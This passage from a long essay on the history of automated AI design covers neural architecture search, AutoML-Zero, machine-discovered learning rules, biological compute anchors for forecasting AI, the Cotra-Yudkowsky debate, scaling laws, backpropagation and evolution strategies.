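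*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2020) compared eight search methods on five image datasets, measuring how much each improved on the average random architecture from its own search space. Many hardly beat that average. In the DARTS space, the paper found that training tricks affected accuracy more than the choice of architecture did, and that the human-designed arrangement of cells mattered more than the operations the search had picked.

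One of these tricks, cutout, hides a random square of each training image so that the network cannot rely on a single detail. In NASNet's own results, cutout reduced one network's error from 3.41% to 2.65%. With cutout, the largest NASNet had an error of 2.40%, and the best human design had 2.56%. The 0.76-point reduction from cutout was more than four times the 0.16-point difference between the searched design and the human one.

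### Why luck was enough

As with Friedberg's programs, the share of good candidates matters more than the size of the space. If 1% of architectures are very good, the chance that 300 random draws include at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. The calculation is the same for the DARTS space, with about 10^18 architectures, and the NASNet space, with about 10^35.

Good candidates were common because people had built them into the search spaces. White and colleagues note that most popular search spaces closely follow the best human designs in their field. In a cell-based space, people have already chosen the operations, the number of blocks, the stacking and the shortcuts between cells, so even a careless choice among the remaining options usually gives a decent network. White and colleagues describe a trade-off in which built-in knowledge makes a search faster but less likely to find anything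 truly new.

That account also predicts when random search should fail, and the evidence fits. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues drew architectures at random from the NASNet space. After short training, the best of these was more than one percentage point less accurate than the best their controller had found. They noted that the gap had been wider in Zoph and Le's original, less restricted space. Evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random search in Real and colleagues' experiments, which gave each method 20,000 evaluations. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods on a series of larger and harder spaces for image classification and object detection. They found substantial gains over random search on some of the large tasks.

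The tests of 2019 and 2020 considerably weakened the claim that search could replace human insight, because people had already built much of the intelligence behind the most famous results into the search spaces. The tests did not prove that architecture search is useless. White and colleagues, who surveyed a field that had produced over 1,000 papers in two years, still credited it with outperforming the best human designs on many tasks.

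### AutoML-Zero

Esteban Real, Chen Liang, David So and Quoc Le responded by removing as much of the human design as they could. In *AutoML-Zero: Evolving Machine Learning Algorithms From Scratch* (2020), they evolved whole learning algorithms, starting from empty programs. Their experiment is the closest modern counterpart to Friedberg's.

Each candidate program had one part that set up the memory, one that made a prediction from an example, and one that learned from the correct answer. Each part was a list of instructions drawn from about 65 mathematical operations at roughly high-school level, such as adding two numbers, multiplying a vector by a matrix or taking a sine. The operations did not include layers, gradients or any other machine-learning concept. Evolution worked as it had for AmoebaNet, by copying good programs with small changes and removing the oldest. A change could insert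 or delete an instruction, alter what an instruction acted on, or replace one of the three parts with random instructions. A program's fitness was how accurately it predicted new examples after learning on small tasks.

On artificial tasks, evolution rediscovered two-layer neural networks and the backpropagation used to train them. The researchers then had the programs distinguish between two classes of simplified CIFAR-10 images. The search began with simple linear predictors and improved them step by step. Later programs added noise to the inputs, multiplied inputs together, normalized their gradients and averaged their weights over time, all techniques that people had already invented. The best program got 84.1% right on held-out pairs of classes, compared with 82.2% for a human-designed two-layer network. When the researchers supplied very little data, the programs evolved something like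 dropout, a human technique that adds noise to keep a network from just memorizing its examples.

Searching for whole programs took far more candidates than architecture search. Even on simple tasks, as few as one in 10^12 programs might work, and a full run scored on the order of 10^12 candidates, compared with 20,000 for AmoebaNet. This was feasible only because the tasks were so small that one processor core could score thousands of programs a second. Random search, which had been strongly competitive in the DARTS search space, fell further behind evolution as the tasks got harder. At a success rate of one in 10^12, it would need about 700 billion draws for an even chance of finding a single working program.

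The "zero" in AutoML-Zero is a slight exaggeration. Researchers had divided each algorithm into setup, prediction and learning, and the system ran the last two in turn for every example. They had also supplied vectors and matrices, which suit neural networks, and a filter that recognized programs equivalent to ones already scored. The programs had no loops, so the search could hardly have produced deep networks. Still, the researchers left out nearly everything specific to neural networks, and the search found neural networks anyway. This is the best evidence in this history that search can recover real insights nobody supplied.

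The search recovered roughly the neural network of the 1980s, with some refinements from later decades. To reach the methods of 2020, it would have to train each candidate on realistic tasks. If scoring a program takes an hour instead of a thousandth of a second, the same search needs 3.6 million times as much computing, even before allowing for the longer programs that modern methods require.

### Which discoveries lasted

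The products of search that people went on using are mostly small parts or starting points, with human work around them.

EfficientNet, which Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le introduced in 2019, is the most successful image network found by search. The search produced only the smallest version. Tan and Le then enlarged it with a rule of their own, which increases the number of layers, their width and the image resolution together in fixed proportions. The largest of the original versions classified 84.3% of ImageNet images correctly with 66 million parameters. An enlarged AmoebaNet had reached the same accuracy with 557 million.

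Swish is an activation function, a formula that a network applies to each number passing between its layers. Prajit Ramachandran, Zoph and Le found it in 2017 by an automatic search over combinations of basic functions. It multiplies its input x by 1/(1 + e^−x), a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so large positive numbers stay almost unchanged and large negative ones become almost zero. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had proposed the same formula in 2016 without such a search. Noam Shazeer of Google later built it into a layer called SwiGLU, which many language models now use, including Meta's Llama models. In his 2020 paper, Shazeer offers no theory of why the new layers work: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Human design in this field also involves a lot of trial and error, so it differs less from search than the forecast assumes.

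*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), by Xiangning Chen, Chen Liang and colleagues, introduced Lion, an optimizer, or rule for turning gradients into changes in a network's weights. The researchers evolved optimizers written as short programs, starting from AdamW, the human-designed standard, rather than an empty program. They then simplified the resulting program by hand. Lion blends the current gradient with a running average of past ones and uses only the sign of the result, so every weight moves up or down by the same amount. It needs less memory than AdamW, and Google adopted it for a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements, but AdamW remained the more common choice for training language models.

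Liang worked on both AutoML-Zero and the project that produced Lion. Only Lion went into commercial use, and the search that found it started from the best methods people had designed, which suggests that building on human design helped.

*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026) treats the choice of architecture and the training of weights as two nested problems, as DARTS does. It concludes that methods built on this structure generally outperform those that sample architectures one by one. If that is right, the field is still moving from trying out architectures and selecting among them toward calculating them.

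### A learning rule discovered by machine

The strongest recent result concerns the second part of Clune's proposal, learning the learning algorithm. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behavior. Researchers have spent decades working out rules for this adjustment. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a machine find one.

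The system has two levels. At the lower level, a population of agents plays many different games, each using a network that chooses actions and makes predictions. At the upper level, a second network serves as the learning rule. It takes in an agent's actions, its predictions and the rewards that followed, and outputs targets toward which the agent should shift its actions and predictions. The system measures how well the agents play after following the rule, computes how changes in the rule would have affected their play, and adjusts the rule by gradient descent. Some of the agents' predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so the rule can determine what is worth predicting.

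A new rule that the system learned on 57 Atari video games outperformed all existing rules on those games, including ones that experts had refined on them for years. It also beat several leading human-designed rules on benchmarks not used to discover it, so overfitting is unlikely to explain its success. AutoML-Zero, by contrast, had mostly rediscovered known methods on toy problems.

Clune's general expectation that machines would learn the learning algorithm therefore looks much more plausible in 2026 than it did in 2019. The rule is weaker evidence for the older forecast, because it came from gradient descent through a structure that people had carefully arranged. People also chose the games, the form of the agents and several of the quantities the agents predict. The games already had scores, so nobody had to write a fitness function for intelligence.

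### Who designed the language models of 2026

As far as public documents show, people designed the architectures of the leading language models, and search contributed details. The published designs descend from the Transformer, which eight researchers at Google devised in 2017. The technical reports on major open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, describe the changes engineers made and their reasons for making them. DeepSeek's report on its 2024 V3 model, for example, explains a more compact way to store earlier text and a network divided into specialized parts, only some of which run for each word. Moonshot's Kimi K2 of 2025 largely followed that design.

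Researchers have tried to find a better Transformer by search. In 2019 So, Liang and Le evolved one from a population seeded with the original Transformer, and in 2021 So and colleagues evolved another, called Primer, which needed considerably less computing to train in their tests. Neither replaced the human design, though a few later models borrowed one of Primer's changes, squaring the output of a standard activation function. White and colleagues describe other searches that keep the Transformer's basic form and choose the number of layers, their width and similar quantities. Nvidia has used this kind of search to trim Meta's Llama models to run faster on its chips.

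The strongest closed models are harder to judge because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose little about how they are built. A search may have set many of the dimensions, and language-model agents may have proposed some of the changes. But nothing the companies have published suggests that a search of the kind Pichai and Zoph described produced the overall design.

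## Estimates of the computing needed to rerun evolution

Evolutionary searches had found filters, formulas and parts of neural networks, but researchers couldn't calculate from these results how much more computing a mind would take. Others tried to estimate this from biology. They estimated how fast a brain computes, or how much computing all the brains in evolutionary history did, and then projected when machines would match it.

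### Moravec's brain-sized computers

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec, then a student at Stanford, tried to make a computer see in stereo and concluded that the machine was far too slow. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence. He thought the field lacked theory, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how Moravec's forecasts grew out of his belief that existing computers were not fast enough.

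In 1974 Moravec estimated that the brain performs about a trillion (10^12) operations per second, a million times as many as the computers AI researchers were using could perform. Intel had recently begun to make a computer on a single chip. Moravec thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo program could connect a million of these in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. As the machine grew, it would be "a platform to evolve the algorithms".

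Nobody started such a project, and the computers in AI laboratories hardly got faster until about 1990. In the mid-1980s Moravec made a more careful estimate from the retina, because it was the part of the nervous system he could best compare with computer vision. A computer needed about a billion operations per second to detect edges and motion as the retina does, and he scaled this up by the number of neurons to get ten trillion for the whole brain. He expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be larger than retinal ones, and got 100 trillion. Computing had begun to get cheaper more quickly by then, so he expected a $1,000 machine to reach the higher figure by about 2030.

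The hardware forecasts were good. Several supercomputers had passed ten trillion operations per second by the early 2000s, and graphics cards costing under $2,000 did so in the second half of the 2010s. Human-level robots did not follow, partly because a computer as fast as one brain can run only one brain at a time. If each candidate needs a year of experience before it can be scored, the machine can evaluate only one candidate a year. Moravec had estimated the computing needed for one evaluation but not how many evaluations the search would take.

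### Counting evolution's neurons

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, tried to estimate the cost of the whole search. They left out most of the history of life, on the ground that engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry of cells, and counted only the period since nervous systems appeared. The calculation has four steps:

1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is a generous assumption, they have 10^24 neurons between them.
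2. Adding a factor of ten for all other animals gives 10^25. (Humans before farming had fewer than 10^18, too few to matter.)
3. Simulating each neuron takes a certain number of operations per second, depending on how much detail the simulation includes.
4. Fitting a billion years of evolution into a one-year run multiplies the required speed by a billion.

The table applies these steps to the listed neuron models. The last column starts from the speed of Japan's K computer, the fastest at the time, at 10^16 operations per second. The calculation assumes that computers become ten times as fast every 6.7 years, which was the recent pace.

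| Neuron model | Operations per second for each neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run | Years of progress from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified models of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 121 to 127 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 141 |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 161 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10^43 to 10^44 | 181 to 188 |

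Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44, but their inputs produce a low end of about 10^34. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* repeats the printed range. The corrected range still spans a factor of 10^10, and all of that spread comes from differences between the neuron models. The estimate is uncertain mainly because people did not understand how brains work, in particular how much of a neuron's detail matters for intelligence.

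The possible reductions are even less certain. Evolution was not directed at intelligence. Much of natural selection involved other things, such as contests between immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom thought that an engineer could avoid this waste, which might reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. With very simple neurons, a reduction of 5 orders would leave a required speed of 10^32, far out of reach. A reduction of 25 would leave 10^12, one ten-thousandth of the K computer's speed. They doubted that the reduction would be large enough for the evolutionary route to succeed soon.

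The estimate also assumes that the search gets as much feedback on partial solutions as evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough guess by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Without such feedback, that many guesses could find a solution of only about 100 to 133 bits, whereas the human genome can hold about six billion bits.

### Was Earth lucky?

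Even a perfect simulation of Earth's history might not produce human-level intelligence again. If only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produced it, the inhabitants of that planet would still look back on a history that led to them, just as they would if intelligence were common. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, and it means that people can't infer from their own existence alone that evolution produces intelligence easily.

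If intelligence evolved on Earth only by a lucky chance, rerunning evolution would mean simulating many planets. At odds of one in a million per planet, the computing estimate would rise by six orders of magnitude, adding about 40 years of progress at the pace in the table.

How likely this is depends partly on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Someone who wakes up in one of the first ten rooms wonders how the coin landed. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were drawn at random from everyone who exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails, so heads is 100 times as likely. The self-indication assumption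 adds that existing is evidence for a larger population. This favors tails by 100 to 1, so the two factors cancel and the odds are even.

The self-indication assumption very strongly favors the view that intelligence evolves easily, because many more observers would then exist. Shulman and Bostrom admit that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, human existence doesn't help to decide how easily intelligence evolves, so the evidence has to come from biology.

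Their main biological evidence is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses developed memory and tool use independently, as did crows and elephants. The selection effect guarantees only that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, so its appearance in other lineages is evidence that getting from a primitive nervous system to a crow's brain did not take extraordinary luck.

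This evidence is limited because it fits three explanations, which Shulman lists in his slides. Human intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the step from crow or chimpanzee to human may be very hard, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain by luck.

The timing of evolution gives some further evidence about how many extremely unlikely steps led to humans. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to open several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Among the successes, very hard locks all take about the same time on average, even if some are much harder than others. The time left at the end is about as long as the time between opening one hard lock and the next. Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left out of 5.5 billion, which suggests fewer than eight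 extremely unlikely steps on the way to humans. The same reasoning makes it very unlikely that more than one such step occurred in the six million years since human and chimpanzee ancestors separated.

The selection effect therefore weakens the sufficiency claim but does not refute it. The claim is safest for the period after nervous systems appeared, which also matters most to engineers because they already have working models of neurons.

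### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, used a similar calculation in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She compared six estimates of the computing needed to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an economic impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She based each one on a quantity from biology and estimated when someone could afford that much computing.

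The evolution anchor was the largest of Cotra's estimates. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor over the history of nervous systems was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose neurons perform roughly 10^4 operations per second. With about 10^21 such animals alive at any time, for about 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 operations. This is close to the lowest estimate in Shulman and Bostrom's calculation, where 10^34 operations per second for a year comes to 3 × 10^41.

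Cotra gave the evolution anchor a 10% chance of being the right guide to the computing needed. She gave 65% to three estimates based on training neural networks somewhat larger than the human brain, 10% to one based on the size of the genome, and 5% to one based on what a single brain computes while growing up. She left the remaining 10% for the possibility that even as much computing as evolution used would not be enough with the methods of 2020. The evolution anchor therefore mattered mostly as a near upper bound, since she thought it 90% likely that this much computing or less would be enough.

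She had several reasons for this confidence. Natural populations grow as large as their habitats allow, which is larger than an efficient search would need, and survival is a noisy test of ability. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 operations, which the animals in evolution together performed in less than a second. If people were no better at search than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

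The blogger Scott Alexander summarized the forecast in *Biological Anchors* as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### The missing world

Cotra gave the 90% on the condition that researchers had "the requisite data and environments". This condition is demanding, because evolution's environment was the whole Earth. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objected that simulating neurons is not enough, because a neuron's activity depends on what the animal sees and touches. Similarly, a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as its own network.

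Sempere did not know how detailed the simulated world would have to be. He estimated that running the video game Minecraft takes about 500 billion operations per second, which is negligible compared with the 10^25 per second needed for the neurons. But one Minecraft world doesn't have room for 10^21 worms. If each worm needed surroundings as demanding as its own copy of Minecraft, the surroundings would take 50 million times as much computing as the brains, and the total would rise from 10^41 operations to about 5 × 10^48. A physically accurate planet would need far more than that.

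Shulman and Bostrom considered the same problem and were more optimistic. They thought an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. That seems likely, but the estimate leaves out the work of designing such an environment. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that exposing a hidden assumption generally makes a forecast less certain, because the model doesn't cover futures in which the assumption is false.

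Other corrections are tiny compared with the uncertainty about the environment. For example, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), Ahuja and Schmidt used a thermodynamic approach to estimate about 1.8 × 10^40, less than a fifth of Cotra's figure.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a critique written as a dialogue with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters, he said, have a graph only for the first, so they extrapolate it and neglect the other two.

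Yudkowsky compared the reasoning behind these estimates to a forecast based on power consumption. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He thought they would use computing just as differently, so he considered biological totals useless for predicting when AI would arrive.

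Yudkowsky had made a similar objection around 2006, when someone on the internet estimated that evolution had used roughly 10^43 operations and concluded that human-level AI was far away. He thought the figure was obviously too high as an estimate of what AI would need. Rerunning evolution appealed to people because it required no idea of how to design a mind, so with any progress in understanding, some other method would need less computing. Under the insight claim, 10^43 operations is roughly what someone with no insight would need, and the requirement falls as insight grows.

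In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered that Cotra had not assumed AI would arrive by any of the routes she described. She argued that by the time one very expensive route becomes affordable, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. Karnofsky used the report this way in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* to support broad probabilities of at least 10% for transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Part of his case for 2100 was that people would by then be able to afford as much computing as all animals in history had performed.

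Yudkowsky had anticipated some of this. His imaginary opponent complains that he can't call an estimate both uninformative and predictably too high, and he concedes that the complaint is partly fair. He replies that the biological method gives very little information about dates and that, for other reasons, he expects AI sooner than Cotra did. He also doubts that the neural-network estimates are true upper bounds, because he suspects that models like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, will stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

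Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also drew different lessons from Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* had forecast human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky concluded that a forecaster can get the hardware right and still have no idea when AI will arrive. Karnofsky thought a forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressive for its time, because most people then thought human-level AI was nowhere near. His argument fairly defends Moravec's general sense of timing, but not the assumption that intelligence would follow soon after the hardware.

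Karnofsky has the stronger logical argument, because an upper bound can be informative even if nobody ever uses the method behind it. But the estimate has to be a real upper bound, and he acknowledged that setting up the trial-and-error process for the most important tasks might be prohibitively difficult. Yudkowsky is right that we can learn almost nothing from the figures about how early AI could come.

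### How the dates look in 2026

Developers seldom publish how much computing their largest models use, but the trend allows a rough estimate. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander gives about 10^23 operations for GPT-3 and reports that the computing used in leading training runs has since grown about 3.6 times a year. Six years of growth at that rate gives roughly 2 × 10^26 operations for the largest runs of 2026. By Cotra's figures, evolution's animals did that much computing in about 20 seconds, and the evolution anchor is some 500 trillion times larger. Yet the systems these runs produced can already do many tasks that take people hours.

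Alexander concludes that Cotra's approach held up well, but that her median date in the 2050s now looks too late. Cotra herself had moved it to 2040 by 2022. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, the improvement in AI methods that lets them reach the same performance with less computing. She had expected methods to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but later data suggested 3.0 times. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, and warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

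Multiplying the growth in computing by the gain in efficiency gives the growth in "effective" computing, which was 10.7 times a year. Cotra's assumptions implied 3.6 times a year, which happens to equal the growth in computing alone. When John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Yudkowsky's critique noted an early sign of this error. He pointed out that Cotra's rate implied that people could match the AI of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and about fifty times as much computing, which he found absurd. But Alexander finds that the improvements since 2020 have mostly come from scaling up known methods, and that the wholly new approach Yudkowsky thought likely has not appeared.

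At the faster growth rate of 10.7 times a year, starting from GPT-3, effective computing would also reach the evolution anchor of 10^41 around 2037. This does not mean that anyone could rerun evolution then. Actual computing would have to grow more than two-million-fold between 2026 and 2037, and better ways to train language models do not reduce the computing needed to simulate a worm.

### What the upper bound can tell a forecaster

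Cotra estimated that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and the age of 32. She doubted that this would be enough to train an AI, partly because the brain starts with what evolution built into it. But the estimate shows how little computation learning can require when the starting design is good. It is seventeen orders of magnitude below 10^41, a difference equal to 114 years of hardware progress at the pace Shulman and Bostrom used.

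Yudkowsky suggested that people who insist on biological estimates should picture the computing needed for AI falling from the high figure toward the low one as knowledge grows. In 1960, someone with an unlimited computer might have had no better plan than to run an enormous tournament of evolving programs. He estimated that gradient descent had since cut the computing needed by about ten orders of magnitude. A forecaster therefore needs to know how quickly people will find better methods, which can't be worked out from either biological figure.

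An upper bound on the computing needed for blind search is still useful against the view that human-level AI is impossible, or at least centuries away. It can't show that AI is far off, as the estimate from around 2006 tried to do, because designed methods may need far less computing. It also doesn't support the forecast that cheap computing will make design unnecessary. In the growth figures that made Cotra's date look too late, better methods account for a factor of 3.0 every year, nearly as much as the growth in computing.

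## Large networks trained by gradient descent and what scaling vindicated

The systems that made Cotra's date look too late are large neural networks. They improved mainly through scaling, which means giving a network more parameters, data and computing, and nobody specified how they should perform their tasks. People who had forecast that cheap computing would produce capable machines without a theory of intelligence can therefore claim some credit. How much they deserve depends on whether training is the kind of search they had in mind and how much of the improvement came from people's ideas.

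### "The Bitter Lesson" and the replies to it

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for relying on computing in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". Researchers tend to work as if their computers will never get faster, so they improve a system by adding what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but the gains level off. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and somebody overtakes them with a simpler method that can use more of it.

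Sutton's examples begin with chess. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed about twenty years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, by Sutton's account, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. His last example is computer vision, which was also Clune's main example.

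Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" named "search and learning" as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Its chess example, Deep Blue, supports the old forecast less than it seems to. The program searched through possible moves, but IBM engineers wrote it, and grandmasters helped them tune how it scored positions. Learning is more relevant because the computer finds much of the program itself, in the form of a network's parameters.

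Sutton wanted designers to stop building in ideas about space, objects and the other contents of minds, and to build only "meta-methods" that can find such things. People still have to invent the meta-methods, so his claim about insight is weaker than Friedberg's.

Six days later the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. His first example was the convolutional network, then the standard design for labeling photographs. Its designers had built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and Brooks thought that making a network learn this would increase the computing needed by many orders of magnitude. People also chose the architecture and training procedure, and used their knowledge to label millions of examples. Brooks said it was "sleight of hand" to claim that such systems succeed without people. He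 wanted to count everything a solution requires, including human work, money and electricity.

Brooks's example was soon out of date. In 2020 Google researchers showed that a Transformer with very little of this structure built in could match the best convolutional networks after training on about 300 million images. More data and computing had replaced a piece of human knowledge, as Sutton would have expected. Brooks also doubted that ever larger training runs were sustainable, but companies have kept enlarging them. His general point has held up better, since the Transformer is also a human design.

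Sutton does not regard language models as a clear case of the bitter lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use massive computing, but said they also put in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

### What more computing buys

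A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure used in the Penn Treebank tests, so a loss of 3.9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 49.

A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the resources used in training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a series of small Transformers and found a relationship of roughly this form:

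L = 1.9 + k / C^0.093

Here L is the loss, C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and k is a constant. The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no amount of computing can remove, because text is never fully predictable.

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.9, which is 2.0 above the floor. Ten times as much computing divides the 2.0 by 10^0.093, or 1.24, so the loss falls to about 3.5 and the perplexity to about 34. Halving the 2.0 takes about 1,700 times as much computing. Other researchers, using different data, have found exponents as high as 0.154, at which the loss falls faster but still slowly.

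These returns look poor, but they are much more predictable than the returns on blind search. Ten times as much blind search can find solutions only about three bits more specific, and it may well find nothing. With a scaling law, each increase in computing lowers the loss by a fairly predictable amount, so a company can use small runs to judge whether a large one is worth the money. De Garis had no such law when he assumed that a network of a billion neurons would be as easy to find as a network of four. But a scaling law predicts only the loss, not which abilities a model with that loss will have.

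### Why training is not blind search

Koza's method selected among many candidates, whereas gradient descent works on a single one and calculates how to improve it.

A network with two parameters is enough to show how. It multiplies its input by the first parameter and then multiplies the result by the second. If the input is 2 and the parameters are 3 and 0.5, the output is 3. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is 4. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient, starts from this error and works backward:

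1. Raising the output slightly would lower the error at a rate of 4 per unit.
2. The second parameter multiplies the number 6, so raising it lowers the error at a rate of 4 × 6 = 24.
3. The first parameter affects the output through the input, 2, and the second parameter, 0.5, so raising it lowers the error at a rate of 4 × 2 × 0.5 = 4.

Gradient descent then adjusts both parameters at once. If it adds a hundredth of each rate to the corresponding parameter, the parameters become 3.04 and 0.74. The output rises to about 4.5, and the error drops from 4 to 0.25.

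Backpropagation saves computation by reusing results. The first step served both parameters, and in a large network the results for each layer serve every parameter in the layers before it. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four. Together they yield the effect of every parameter with about as much computation as three forward passes. This total of about six operations per parameter for each token is why *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates training computation as C ≈ 6ND, for N parameters and D tokens.

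Without backpropagation, someone could change one parameter slightly, run the network again and see whether the error fell. Testing every parameter this way in a network with a billion parameters takes 1,000,000,001 forward passes, one for the original network and one for each change. Backpropagation gets the same information with about 333 million times less computation. At the pace of Moore's law, computing power would take about 57 years to grow by that factor, and training repeats the calculation many thousands of times.

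Backpropagation provides the credit assignment that Friedberg's learner lacked. It also gets around Turing's worry that a reward conveys at most one binary digit, since text supplies a right answer at every token and the gradient turns each answer into a correction for every parameter. But it requires the error to change smoothly as the parameters change, so people build networks out of smooth operations, and nobody can apply the method directly to Friedberg's instructions or Koza's trees. Much of the power of gradient descent depends on this design choice about the form of a solution.

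### Evolution strategies

Testing parameters one at a time is an unfairly weak opponent for backpropagation. An evolution strategy changes all of them at once. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, tried a simple version at OpenAI. Their program made many copies of a network, added small random numbers to all the parameters of each copy, and scored the copies on a task. It then updated the original by the rule

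θ ← θ + (α / nσ) × Σ Fᵢεᵢ,

where θ is the list of parameters, n is the number of copies, Fᵢ is the score of copy i, εᵢ is the random change that produced it, σ is the size of the changes and α is the step size. The original moves toward changes that scored well, more than toward those that scored badly.

The method taught a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes, using 1,440 processors in parallel. On most Atari games, it matched the final performance of A3C, a standard gradient-based method, but needed three to ten times as much data. Omitting backpropagation and one other component cut computation by about two-thirds, which partly offset the need for more data. The method suited large clusters very well because each processor could regenerate the others' random changes, so they had to exchange only scores. But it was brittle until the researchers changed how the networks normalized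 their inputs.

Salimans and colleagues noted that the number of steps needed generally grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but that the number of directions that matter may be much smaller. For example, giving a model two copies of every input doubles its parameters without making the problem harder.

Most researchers still assumed that evolution strategies could not handle language models with billions of parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, showed that the method could fine-tune them, that is, adapt them to a task after their initial training on a large body of text. They used a population of 30 model copies, while earlier work, by their account, had used 10,000 or more for networks with millions of parameters or fewer.

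Their main test was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement-learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
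| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All the methods evaluated the same number of training examples, and the researchers tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model but used one setting for the evolution strategy. The result is a success for evolutionary search in a space of billions of dimensions. But Countdown is a narrow task whose answers a computer can check, and every model in the table had already been pretrained by gradient descent.

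### What pretraining does for the search

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) measured how much pretraining helps random search. Gan and Isola randomly changed the parameters of Qwen models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and counted how often a changed model did better on a task by a given margin. The share of improvements rose steadily with model size. Good solutions were very rare around small or untrained networks, but common enough around large pretrained ones to find by guessing.

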